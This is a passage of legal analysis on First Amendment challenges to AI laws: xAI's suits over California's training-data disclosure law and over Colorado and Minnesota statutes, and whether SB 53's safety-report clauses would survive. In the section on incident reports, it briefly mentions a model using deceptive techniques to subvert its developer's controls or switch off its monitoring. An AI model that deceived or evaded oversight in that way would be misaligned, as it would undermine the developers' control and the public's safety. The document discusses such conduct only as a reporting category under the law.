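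xAI won an early point on the merits that could have decided the case. Bernal found that AB 2013 makes companies give statements directly to the public, rather than file reports with the government. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) traces this reasoning to *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on an Oregon law about drug prices. Under *Stolfi*, requirements to make direct statements generally get strict scrutiny unless the statements are commercial speech, so California needed that exception to avoid strict scrutiny.

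The usual signs that speech is commercial are that it is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. A dataset summary fits poorly, because it isn't an advertisement and xAI would rather not publish it. But courts designed those criteria for advertising. Under *Stolfi*, a required disclosure can also count as commercial speech if it tells the parties to an actual or potential transaction something about that transaction. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal thought AB 2013 did "precisely" that. A customer choosing between models might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

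He also rejected the claim that California was trying to change Grok's answers. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases," but it came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from a legislator. The milder phrase about identifying biases is harder to dismiss on those grounds, but helping the public look for bias is different from telling a developer what its model should say.

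xAI's closest precedent was *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case that Musk's social media company brought against another California law, AB 587. That law made social media companies report how they moderated particular kinds of posts, such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny. It held that companies would have to restate their practices in the state's vocabulary and so reveal their opinions on politically charged subjects. The court added that a platform's existing terms of service might well be commercial speech. It objected to the opinions, then, more than to the disclosure.

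Bernal distinguished AB 2013 from that law, as the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026) noted in its brief supporting California on appeal. He saw "nothing political" in wanting to know what a model learned from. That is convincing for dates, licenses and sizes, but less so for two items that xAI has stressed on appeal: how the datasets further the system's "intended purpose," and the purpose of any cleaning. LASST answered that nobody disputes why developers clean data. That is true of removing duplicates, but a developer that filters out text it considers hateful or politically slanted makes a judgment much like a content moderator's. If the Ninth Circuit objects to those two requirements, it could block them for xAI and leave the rest in force.

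### Two tests on one law

Because Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech, he had two possible tests to choose from. The lenient *Zauderer* test requires a disclosure rule to be factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and he wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that AB 2013 was. He declined to use *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely applied it outside misleading advertising, and chose intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* instead.

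This was more cautious than Ninth Circuit precedent required. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a challenge to a city's notice about cell phone radiation, the court held that *Zauderer* also applies to disclosures that do not prevent deception. LASST relied on that case, on similar rulings from other circuits, and on the Supreme Court's reference to *Zauderer* in *Moody*.

Under *Central Hudson*, California must show that it has a substantial interest, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. The state said it wanted to inform consumers. Bernal noted that consumer "curiosity" alone is generally not enough, but he thought the litigation might reveal something more. xAI doubted that dataset summaries were of any use to consumers. Bernal said this "strains credulity," although he allowed that evidence might later show their value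 to be limited. He also left open whether the law was more extensive than necessary.

The judge denied the injunction on March 4 because, with so much undecided, he found only a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. That phrase sounds close to the "serious questions" standard in the Ninth Circuit's sliding-scale test, but xAI had described the test as requiring a "substantial likelihood of success." Under the sliding scale, xAI would also have had to show that the hardships tipped sharply in its favor, which would have been hard because it had already posted a disclosure and faced no enforcement action.

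### What developers have published

Developers have begun to supply evidence on whether the summaries help anyone, which is partly a factual question. xAI called its disclosure "high-level" and "limited," said it revealed no trade secrets, and feared that California would find it insufficient. The motion cites the disclosure as the company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, a title that suggests a safety policy more than a description of datasets.

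OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue. Both had posted AB 2013 disclosures by January 2026, and Sokhansanj judged them high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. The attorney general had not issued guidance or enforced the law by then, so developers had no official standard for how much detail was enough.

These disclosures are modestly useful. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. A summary may name a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A business buyer might learn that a model's training data includes personal information, but not whose or how much.

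The vagueness weakens both sides' arguments in court. If general statements satisfy AB 2013, complying places little burden on xAI, and its claim of constitutional injury looks exaggerated. But general statements make it harder for California to prove that the law directly advances consumers' interests. Requiring more detail would strengthen both the state's argument about benefits and xAI's argument about burdens. The lack of detail clearly favors the state only under *Zauderer*, where the state has to prove much less about how well a disclosure works.

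### The appeal

xAI filed its opening brief in May 2026 and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Much of the brief attacks the finding of commercial speech. The company argued that the category covers only speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and that it has no economic motive to describe its data. It also argued that *Stolfi* does not apply, because the Oregon law involved reports to a state agency.

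LASST had good answers to these points. The Supreme Court opinion that xAI cited for its definition says commercial speech is "usually defined" that way, and xAI had left out "usually." The argument about a missing economic motive would also apply to disclosures of saturated fat, which no food company is eager to advertise. The Oregon agency in *Stolfi* publishes most of what it receives, and Bernal had cited the case mainly to show that criteria for advertising are a poor fit for required disclosures. *Stolfi* may not last, since a request to stay the decision was pending at the Supreme Court in July, but LASST argued that the Ninth Circuit's older cases would support AB 2013 without it.

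xAI's better argument concerns the burden of proof. It said that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had asserted, and that Bernal had refused the injunction on speculation that the state might someday prove more, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). *Central Hudson* puts the burden on the state. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a religious-freedom case, the Supreme Court held that the burdens at the injunction stage follow the burdens at trial. If so, a thin record should have counted against California, and Bernal counted it against xAI. The state can reply that it asserted more than curiosity, or that *Zauderer* applies and requires far less proof.

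In California's July answer, Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that AB 2013 gives consumers facts for choosing among AI models and called this "classic commercial speech," as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also described transparency as "an important governmental interest," according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

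Outside groups then filed briefs supporting the state, including the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often litigates against government limits on speech. In the institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, legal fellow Stephany Kim argued that AI companies should not be the ones to decide what the public learns about their systems. The institute asked the court to apply a more relaxed standard of review to laws that spread accurate information about products, and said in its summary of the brief that AB 2013 does not appear to unduly burden xAI's speech.

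AI researchers and two organizations, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, filed another brief. They warned that undisclosed training data can hide illegal material, personal information and benchmark contamination (test questions that inflate a model's scores). Such problems "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone," they wrote, as quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done it.

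These interests are weightier than curiosity, but AB 2013 only partly serves them. The item on data cleaning might lead a developer to mention that it removed weapons-related material, but no item covers benchmark contamination. The Supreme Court also said in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) that judges applying *Central Hudson* may not substitute other interests for those the state puts forward. The briefs will therefore help most if California has made the same arguments itself, or if the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer* instead.

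xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18, 2026, to reverse Bernal's ruling. The court had not published a decision by November 28, Popular AI reported.

### What each test would mean for other disclosure laws

The reasoning in that decision could matter more than the result. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the wider effects depend on the level of scrutiny.

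| Test | AB 2013 | Other disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Would probably fall, since model cards and outside testing are less restrictive ways to inform consumers | Nearly any could be open to challenge, including some unrelated to AI |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Uncertain; depends on evidence that the summaries are useful | Laws with a well-documented purpose could survive, but companies would have a stronger basis to sue and cause delay |
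| *Zauderer* | Would probably survive, with some doubt about the questions on purpose | Most factual disclosures would be safe; demands for opinions would not |

Strict scrutiny would be the most disruptive result, but it is the least likely. To apply it, the Ninth Circuit would have to hold that facts about a product on sale are not commercial speech, which would contradict much of its own precedent. Ben Rashkovich of LASST told Transformer that the courts would probably lean toward California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that joined LASST's brief, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low." Both want California to win, but they also have reasons to emphasize the danger, which makes their optimism more credible.

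A ruling would bind federal courts in nine western states, so it would apply to challenges there against California's SB 53 and disclosure laws in Washington and Oregon. It would not bind courts hearing challenges to New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, although judges there could find the reasoning persuasive.

The Ninth Circuit could also rule more narrowly. It might agree with xAI about the burden of proof and send the case back to Bernal to reconsider, leaving AB 2013 in force in the meantime. Or it might uphold the denial under *Central Hudson* without ruling on *Zauderer*. California would then keep its law but would have to gather evidence that someone uses the summaries.

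## Whether required AI safety reports could be struck down

While xAI's appeal over training data was pending, the Ninth Circuit decided a case that is more relevant to the frontier safety laws. On November 9, 2026, a panel ruled on two California laws that make large companies publish climate reports. The panel let the state require figures on a company's own emissions, but found that it probably cannot require reports on the emissions of the company's suppliers and customers, or on how climate change could hurt the company's business.

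That ruling binds other Ninth Circuit panels, including the one hearing xAI's appeal, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. It matters for AI safety because the frontier safety laws require developers to provide both records of what they have done and judgments about what their models might do.

### The climate ruling

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's suit over California's climate disclosure laws is called *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on appeal. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing about them. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB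 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

SB 253 divides a company's emissions into three groups. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, such as furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 emissions come from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 emissions are the other indirect emissions from its suppliers and customers.

In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright refused to block either law. Alston & Bird (2025) reported that he found disclosures of all three kinds of emissions "factual in nature" but thought climate-risk assessments were "more than factual information." The Ninth Circuit reviewed every part of the laws more strictly than he had.

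| Required report | Wright's test | Ninth Circuit's test | Result of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | *Zauderer* | Intermediate scrutiny | California may require it |
| Scope 3 emissions | *Zauderer* | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risk | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets," since high emissions may signal lower returns. Companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy, according to the extracts in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court applied intermediate scrutiny and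 did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test might apply.

California passed that test partly because the court credited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. The court rejected the state's argument about preventing misleading speech because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains.

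Scope 3 figures did not count as commercial speech because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct." A company would have to collect them from its suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement, since California could instead encourage voluntary reports or publish its own estimates. The state also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

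The court objected to SB 261 because it required companies to state opinions. To describe its climate risks, a company has to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should affect its strategy. Nguyen called this "a speculative and contested policy question." She noted that California could pursue its aims by rewarding voluntary disclosure or by regulating emissions directly.

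This part of the ruling is the most worrying for laws that require AI safety reports. A company's exposure to wildfires or new carbon rules seems at least as relevant to investors as its emissions, and public companies already describe such risks in their federal filings. If SB 261 still compelled noncommercial speech, then relevance to a financial decision is not enough to make a disclosure commercial speech when the court considers it subjective and political.

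The panel was unanimous on SB 261. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). Wright must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If it cannot, California could lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports too. Either side generally had until about November 23 to ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and The Dispute Index's timeline, updated that day, listed no such request. The ruling covers only the preliminary injunction, so California can still present more evidence to Wright.

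### Assessing risks to children

The Ninth Circuit had already blocked a risk assessment requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. The act required online businesses to assess whether services that children were likely to use could expose children to harm, including harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The attorney general could demand the assessment but had to keep it confidential.

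NetChoice sued over a California law, and in August 2024 Judge Smith held in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that the law compelled speech because it made businesses "opine on potential harm to children." According to Business2Community, the court rejected California's arguments that confidential reports are not compelled speech and that the law regulated only conduct.

*Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the Ninth Circuit's reasons for applying strict scrutiny. The assessments called for subjective opinions, covered harm from other people's speech, and were "disconnected from any economic transaction." Businesses also had to protect children from the content they identified as harmful, so California was in effect making them decide which speech was dangerous and act on that decision.

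In the opinion, Smith suggested that the state might still be able to make businesses measure and report other risks that their services create. These assessments were a problem because the risk they covered was children seeing speech the state disfavored. The distinction matters well beyond AI, since 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws at the time required assessments of risky data processing, by National Law Review's count.

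A second ruling in the case, on March 12, 2026, left the holding on risk assessments in place. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the court lifted the injunction on the act's coverage definition and age-estimation rule. The court kept the injunction on the act's limits on manipulative design and certain uses of children's data, because those rules were probably too vague. It also criticized NetChoice for attacking whole provisions without enough evidence about how they apply, writing that "[f]acial challengers must clear a high bar" (quoted in EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, 2026).

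NetChoice met that standard in 2024 because every covered business had the same duty to give an opinion. A developer challenging a frontier safety law could argue similarly, since all large developers must publish the same kinds of documents.

### The frontier safety laws, clause by clause

No court has ruled on these clauses in the frontier safety laws, so the table is an analysis of how the Ninth Circuit's distinctions might apply, mainly to California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow SB 53 closely.

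| Clause | Fact or prediction? | Whose conduct? | Who receives it? | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection (SB 53) | Neither; regulates how employers treat staff | Developer's | Employees receive a notice of their rights | Very low |
| Incident reports | Mostly past events | Mostly the developer's model; sometimes an attacker | The state | Low |
| Following one's own framework | Neither; regulates conduct | Developer's | Nobody | Low, but depends on the duty to publish |
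| Independent audits (SB 315) | Compliance is a fact; adequacy is an opinion | Developer's | Publication would raise the risk | Low to moderate |
| Publishing a safety framework | Current practices, plans and risk thresholds | Developer's | The public | Moderate |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Test results are facts; conclusions are predictions | Developer's model and the people who might misuse it | The public; for internal use, the state | Highest |

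SB 53's whistleblower clause is the least likely to be struck down because it hardly touches the developer's speech. It forbids retaliation and any policy or contract that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" certain dangers or violations. It applies regardless of what the employer says about AI. Another California law, SB 399, bars employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about the employer's political or religious views. In October 2026, Judge Tallman (2026) applied strict scrutiny in *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* and kept SB 399 blocked because it took effect only when employers expressed opinions on those subjects.

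#### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires incident reports to include the date, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Businesses already file similar reports about workplace deaths, and regulators could hardly do without them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but the 2024 *NetChoice* ruling shows that confidentiality alone does not protect a reporting requirement from being struck down.

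Most of the incidents that developers must report involve actual death, injury or damage. The one exception is when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The developer must report this if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

A challenger would probably concentrate on that phrase because it requires judgment. Two careful engineers could agree on the fact that a model switched off its monitoring and still disagree about whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. California could answer that every reporting law has a threshold of seriousness, and that a doctor who reports a suspected side effect must also use judgment. The state has the better argument. Even if the state lost, a court could block this one category and leave the others in force.

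#### Following one's own framework

SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to "comply with its own frontier AI framework." If a developer promises in its framework to run tests before release and then skips them, the violation is its failure to run them. Regulators have long used similar reasoning to punish companies for breaking their published privacy policies.

A developer could object that it didn't make the promise voluntarily. It could argue that California required it to write the framework and then made the framework enforceable, so the penalty is a consequence of compelled speech. But this argument works only if the duty to publish is unconstitutional. A court that struck down that duty might also strike down the penalty, or it might let California enforce frameworks that developers chose to publish.

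The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so that ban should be easier to defend, but it would not apply to a developer that stayed silent.

#### Publishing the framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. It describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for unreleased model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), and internal governance.

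A challenger would compare the frontier safety laws to SB 261, which also required companies to describe the measures they were taking. Those measures are facts about the companies' own conduct, but the Ninth Circuit still found all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional. The frontier safety laws set one definition of catastrophic risk for all developers, and California's requires a framework to cover the possibility of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms." A developer that considers this danger remote must still write about it in the state's terms. The Ninth Circuit objected to the same thing in the social media case *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

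California's best argument is that the developer chooses the content. SB 53 lists the subjects a developer must cover, but it does not set a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous or require anyone to agree that a catastrophe is likely. A developer can describe who approves a release and how it protects its model weights without expressing a political view. The frameworks that developers published voluntarily before SB 53 also help the state, because they make the required document look more like a company's terms of service than a forced opinion.

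Voluntary publication helps the challenger on one point because it suggests that California could get frameworks without requiring them, although the legislature found voluntary reporting uneven. California still has a reasonable chance of defending the clause, especially the parts about security and governance. The thresholds are more vulnerable to challenge because a developer has to decide what counts as a catastrophic capability in order to describe them.

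#### Summarizing catastrophic-risk assessments

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

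The challenger has three good arguments. First, a finding that a model poses a low risk of mass death is a prediction about something that has never happened, and experts and politicians dispute how to make such predictions. Second, much of the danger depends on what third parties do, such as whether terrorists will use a model to build a weapon, so the developer has to estimate outsiders' conduct, much as in Scope 3 reports. Third, the people the law aims to protect are mostly bystanders who neither buy the model nor invest in the developer. This last argument is even stronger when the developer uses a model internally, because that model may not be for sale at all.

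California can distinguish both Ninth Circuit cases. SB 261 required a company to predict how the outside world would affect its business, while SB 53 concerns dangers that the company's product could create for other people, which is the usual subject of a product warning. The children's law was about exposure to disfavored speech, whereas SB 53 is about deaths, injuries and property damage. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that a model provides if similar information is publicly available elsewhere, which makes the law harder to portray as an attack on ideas.

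The state could add that a summary of an assessment records work already done. If a developer tested whether access to a model helped biologists plan an experiment better, the test, the participants and the score are all facts. The developer's conclusion is an opinion, but the law does not require a particular conclusion. The state could also argue that information about harm to bystanders can be commercial even though bystanders do not buy models, because the Ninth Circuit accepted that Scope 1 emissions were commercial information when most of the harm from them falls on people who are not investors.

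Precedent on product disclosures only partly helps California. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that required drug-price reports were commercial speech because they contained "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market. Safety test results are specific to a product but aren't ordinary economic information, though a hospital or bank choosing a model would still want to know whether its safeguards fail under attack.

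The level of scrutiny would probably decide the case. Under intermediate scrutiny, California would need to show that the summaries directly advance a substantial state interest. Preventing mass casualties is obviously such an interest, but evidence that the summaries advance it is likely to be thin. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so there has been little time for studies like those of emissions reporting.

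The reporting requirement would have a much harder time surviving strict scrutiny. A judge could ask why California did not rely on voluntary reports, run its own tests, or receive the assessments confidentially. The state can defend rejecting voluntary reports and its own tests better than it could in *Sanchez*. It can estimate a company's emissions from industry averages, but averages reveal little about a new AI model, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Confidential filing is harder to argue against, because the state could use the information for emergency planning without publishing it. California would have to prove that public scrutiny itself makes developers more careful.

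The outcome for this clause is the hardest of the six to predict. If the Ninth Circuit followed its reasoning on SB 261, it could well strike down the requirement to state conclusions about risk. The requirements to disclose test results and the involvement of outside evaluators have a better chance of surviving, because these are facts about the developer's own product and work.

#### Independent audits

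Much of what Illinois's audit clause requires is conduct, namely hiring an auditor and giving it access to records. Laws already impose both duties on public companies. Speech becomes an issue when the auditor reports its findings, particularly if the developer has to publish them.

Whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework is a factual question, but an auditor who judges whether those tests were good enough is giving an opinion. A developer could object to paying for and publicizing an opinion it rejects. Illinois would reply that readers can tell the auditor's views from the developer's. An audit also gives a court more reason to regard the developer's own report as factual, because someone else has checked it.

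### Other courts may see it differently

*Sanchez* does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. New York also has a helpful precedent from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), that court applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to a Vermont law requiring labels on products containing mercury, even though the labels were meant more to protect health and the environment than to prevent deception. New York could argue that *Zauderer* also applies to required disclosures of a developer's test results and security practices.

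In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit rejected an Illinois requirement to put an "18" sticker on video games that met the state's definition of sexually explicit. The court considered the sticker a subjective and controversial message. A safety report leaves far more room for explanation than a sticker, but a developer could cite the case against a requirement to judge whether its AI poses a catastrophic risk.

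### How drafting changes the answer

Small changes in wording could change which side of the Ninth Circuit's line a clause falls on. Suppose a state required a developer to "state the likelihood that this model will contribute to a biological attack." The developer would have to predict how criminals will behave, how governments will respond and how biology will progress. This requirement would resemble SB 261 and share some of the Scope 3 problem.

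The state could instead require the developer to list the biological-weapons tests it ran, who ran them, the scores, and the safeguards in place on the day of release. All of this concerns the developer's own product and past conduct. If the developer ran no such tests, it could say so. SB 53 falls between these versions because it requires results but ties them to the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

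Legislators could also require test results in one clause and the developer's conclusions in another, and state that each clause remains in force if the other is struck down. California and New York already have general severability clauses, but a judge can more easily remove a separate paragraph than divide a single reporting requirement. The issue is unresolved for SB 253, where a valid duty to report a company's own emissions could be struck down along with the Scope 3 rule.

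A state that wants courts to treat safety reports as commercial speech should also put evidence in the legislative record that customers, insurers or investors use the reports and that reporting changes what developers do. California's studies of emissions reporting helped save its Scope 1 and 2 requirements. A general finding that transparency is good would help less, particularly under strict scrutiny.

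States could also rely less on required reports and more on required safety measures. In *Sanchez* the court named direct regulation of emissions as a less restrictive alternative to climate-risk reports. By that reasoning, a law that orders developers to test their models and secure their weights might be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that makes them publish their opinions about danger. Developers that prefer disclosure to direct regulation therefore have a reason not to challenge reporting requirements on these grounds.

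Limiting required reports to facts can make them less useful, however. A table of test scores may mean little to a reader who does not know which score would have stopped the release. The developer's explanation of why it considers a model safe is often the most useful part of a safety report, but it is also the part a court is most likely to call opinion.

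## The free-speech case against rules on model design and output

Developers can also use the First Amendment against laws that regulate models directly instead of requiring reports about them. xAI argues that designing a model is a form of expression, so a law that makes a developer change the design also makes it change its speech. No court has ruled on this theory. A non-enforcement agreement suspended the Colorado case. According to MPR News (2026), Judge Donovan Frank denied an injunction in Minnesota on other grounds and left the constitutional issues, which he called "complex," for later.

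### xAI's argument

xAI's complaint against Colorado contains the fullest version of the theory, which has three premises.

The first is that building a model involves expressive choices. Developers choose the training data, write ideal answers for the model to imitate, and give human raters rubrics for scoring its responses. One developer might reward candor about a politically sensitive subject, while another might penalize anything that could offend. Developers also write system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with every query. xAI gives the example of a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to say that the best basketball player is the local star rather than Denver's.

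The second premise is that a model's outputs are speech, either because they express the developer's choices or because users have a right to receive them. To support the users' right, xAI cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mail containing foreign political propaganda. The Americans who wanted to read the material had First Amendment rights, even though its foreign authors did not. By that reasoning, users would have a right to receive Grok's answers even though no human wrote them.

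The third premise is that a law regulates speech if it forces changes to training, system prompts or outputs. xAI said it would have to retrain Grok, re-weight its data or add filters to meet Colorado's duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. It also called the duty content-based, because the duty covered outputs used in decisions about jobs and loans but not outputs about protein folding. If all three premises are right, such a law usually has to survive strict scrutiny.

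This theory applies well beyond discrimination rules. xAI's list of developers' value judgments includes filters that screen for instructions on making weapons of mass destruction. If all these judgments are protected expression, a state that requires developers to install such filters is also regulating speech.

### How much of a model's design is expressive

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed of other people's posts under its own content rules. xAI argues that training a model is expressive in the same way. But the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, without applying any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned in a separate opinion whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell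 an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool works out what is hateful.

Some parts of a chatbot's design are closer to editing than others. People at xAI wrote in Grok's system prompt that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the evidence supports them. A state order to delete that sentence would interfere directly with editorial policy. In the first stage of training, by xAI's own account, a model instead learns patterns in its data "without being explicitly programmed with human-defined rules." The developer chooses the data but does not decide in advance how the model will answer most questions.

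xAI's examples of expression are uneven too. The complaint cites a blogger who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to fill up a car. Only Grok answered "drive," and xAI blamed the other answers on "some form of eco-bias." More likely, the other models overlooked that the car had to be at the pump. A reasoning error expresses nothing. Google's Gemini is a better example. It drew German soldiers of the 1940s as people of color after Google had deliberately tuned it to show a range of people.

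A court could therefore protect system prompts and rubrics on political subjects without accepting that "every choice" in a model's design is expression.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The best-known ruling on the second premise went against a developer. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model would qualify. She also treated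 the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the suit over a teenager's suicide, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

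xAI's argument from users' rights is stronger than its argument that it is the speaker. People use chatbots to read about politics, law and medicine. If a state banned chatbot answers that criticized the governor, it would be hard to defend the ban on the ground that a machine had composed them. But a right to receive information does not obviously include a right to a particular training method, and certainly not to poor security around a model's weights. The argument helps developers most against laws that remove answers users want.

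### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In Minnesota, xAI mainly argues that the law is overbroad, meaning it is invalid on its face because too many of its applications violate the First Amendment. News From The States reported that one of xAI's examples is an AI-generated picture President Trump posted of himself, the vice president and some cabinet members in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The men are bare-chested, and xAI says the law counts a man's breast as an "intimate part." The law's definition of "nudify" depends on what a picture shows and how realistic it looks, and does not mention satire or consent.

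The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that xAI cannot assert the rights of users who want to make nudified images, because the company forbids such images and has sued users for making them. It also argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. xAI calls its image generator, Grok Imagine, a "tool" and describes the results as "images and videos that users create."

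That description is awkward for xAI, which told the Colorado court that its design choices were its own expression. Other states can use the Minnesota description against xAI's Colorado argument, although the two positions are not strictly contradictory, since an image editor differs from a chatbot that answers questions about politics.

Minnesota also argued that it was regulating the conduct of offering the public a tool with a certain feature. It relied on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit upheld an order against DVD-decrypting software because the order targeted what the code did. Minnesota also said xAI had not shown that the law's unconstitutional applications outweighed its valid ones, which include those involving child sexual abuse material. Legislators had seen an estimate that users of one social media site's AI tool made about 3 million photorealistic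 sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

The state's best argument is its comparison of the law's valid and invalid applications. A few political jokes matter little next to images on that scale, although xAI can say that its filters already block most of the harmful ones. Minnesota is less convincing when it says the ban has nothing to do with content, because whether a picture breaks the law depends on what it depicts. *Corley* also helps the state less than Minnesota suggests. The Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech, and it applied intermediate scrutiny because of the code's function rather than ignoring the First Amendment.

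The Justice Department's filing in the case added little on these questions. According to Constantin, the department took no position on the injunction and argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law.

xAI's best argument may be about strict liability. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. Otherwise booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. Minnesota's law gives developers a similar reason to block too much. Kosseff thinks the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before an AI company is liable. Texas avoided much of the problem. Its nudification law makes a site or app owner liable if the owner knew that the person depicted had not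 consented, or failed to remove the image promptly after a complaint, according to the Free Speech Center.

### Election deepfakes and Section 230

Courts have ruled more often on deepfakes about elections. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls, who had posted an AI-generated parody of Kamala Harris, challenged two California laws from 2024. One banned people from distributing certain deceptive election content. Judge John Mendez blocked most of that law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025, because it restricted speech based on content and California had less restrictive ways to counter falsehoods. Under the ruling, a video does not lose First Amendment protection because it was made with AI. But Kohls was a human satirist with a message, so his case is little help in deciding whether the developer of his software was speaking too.

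The other California law required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down without deciding the free-speech question. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents states from holding an online service liable for content someone else provided.

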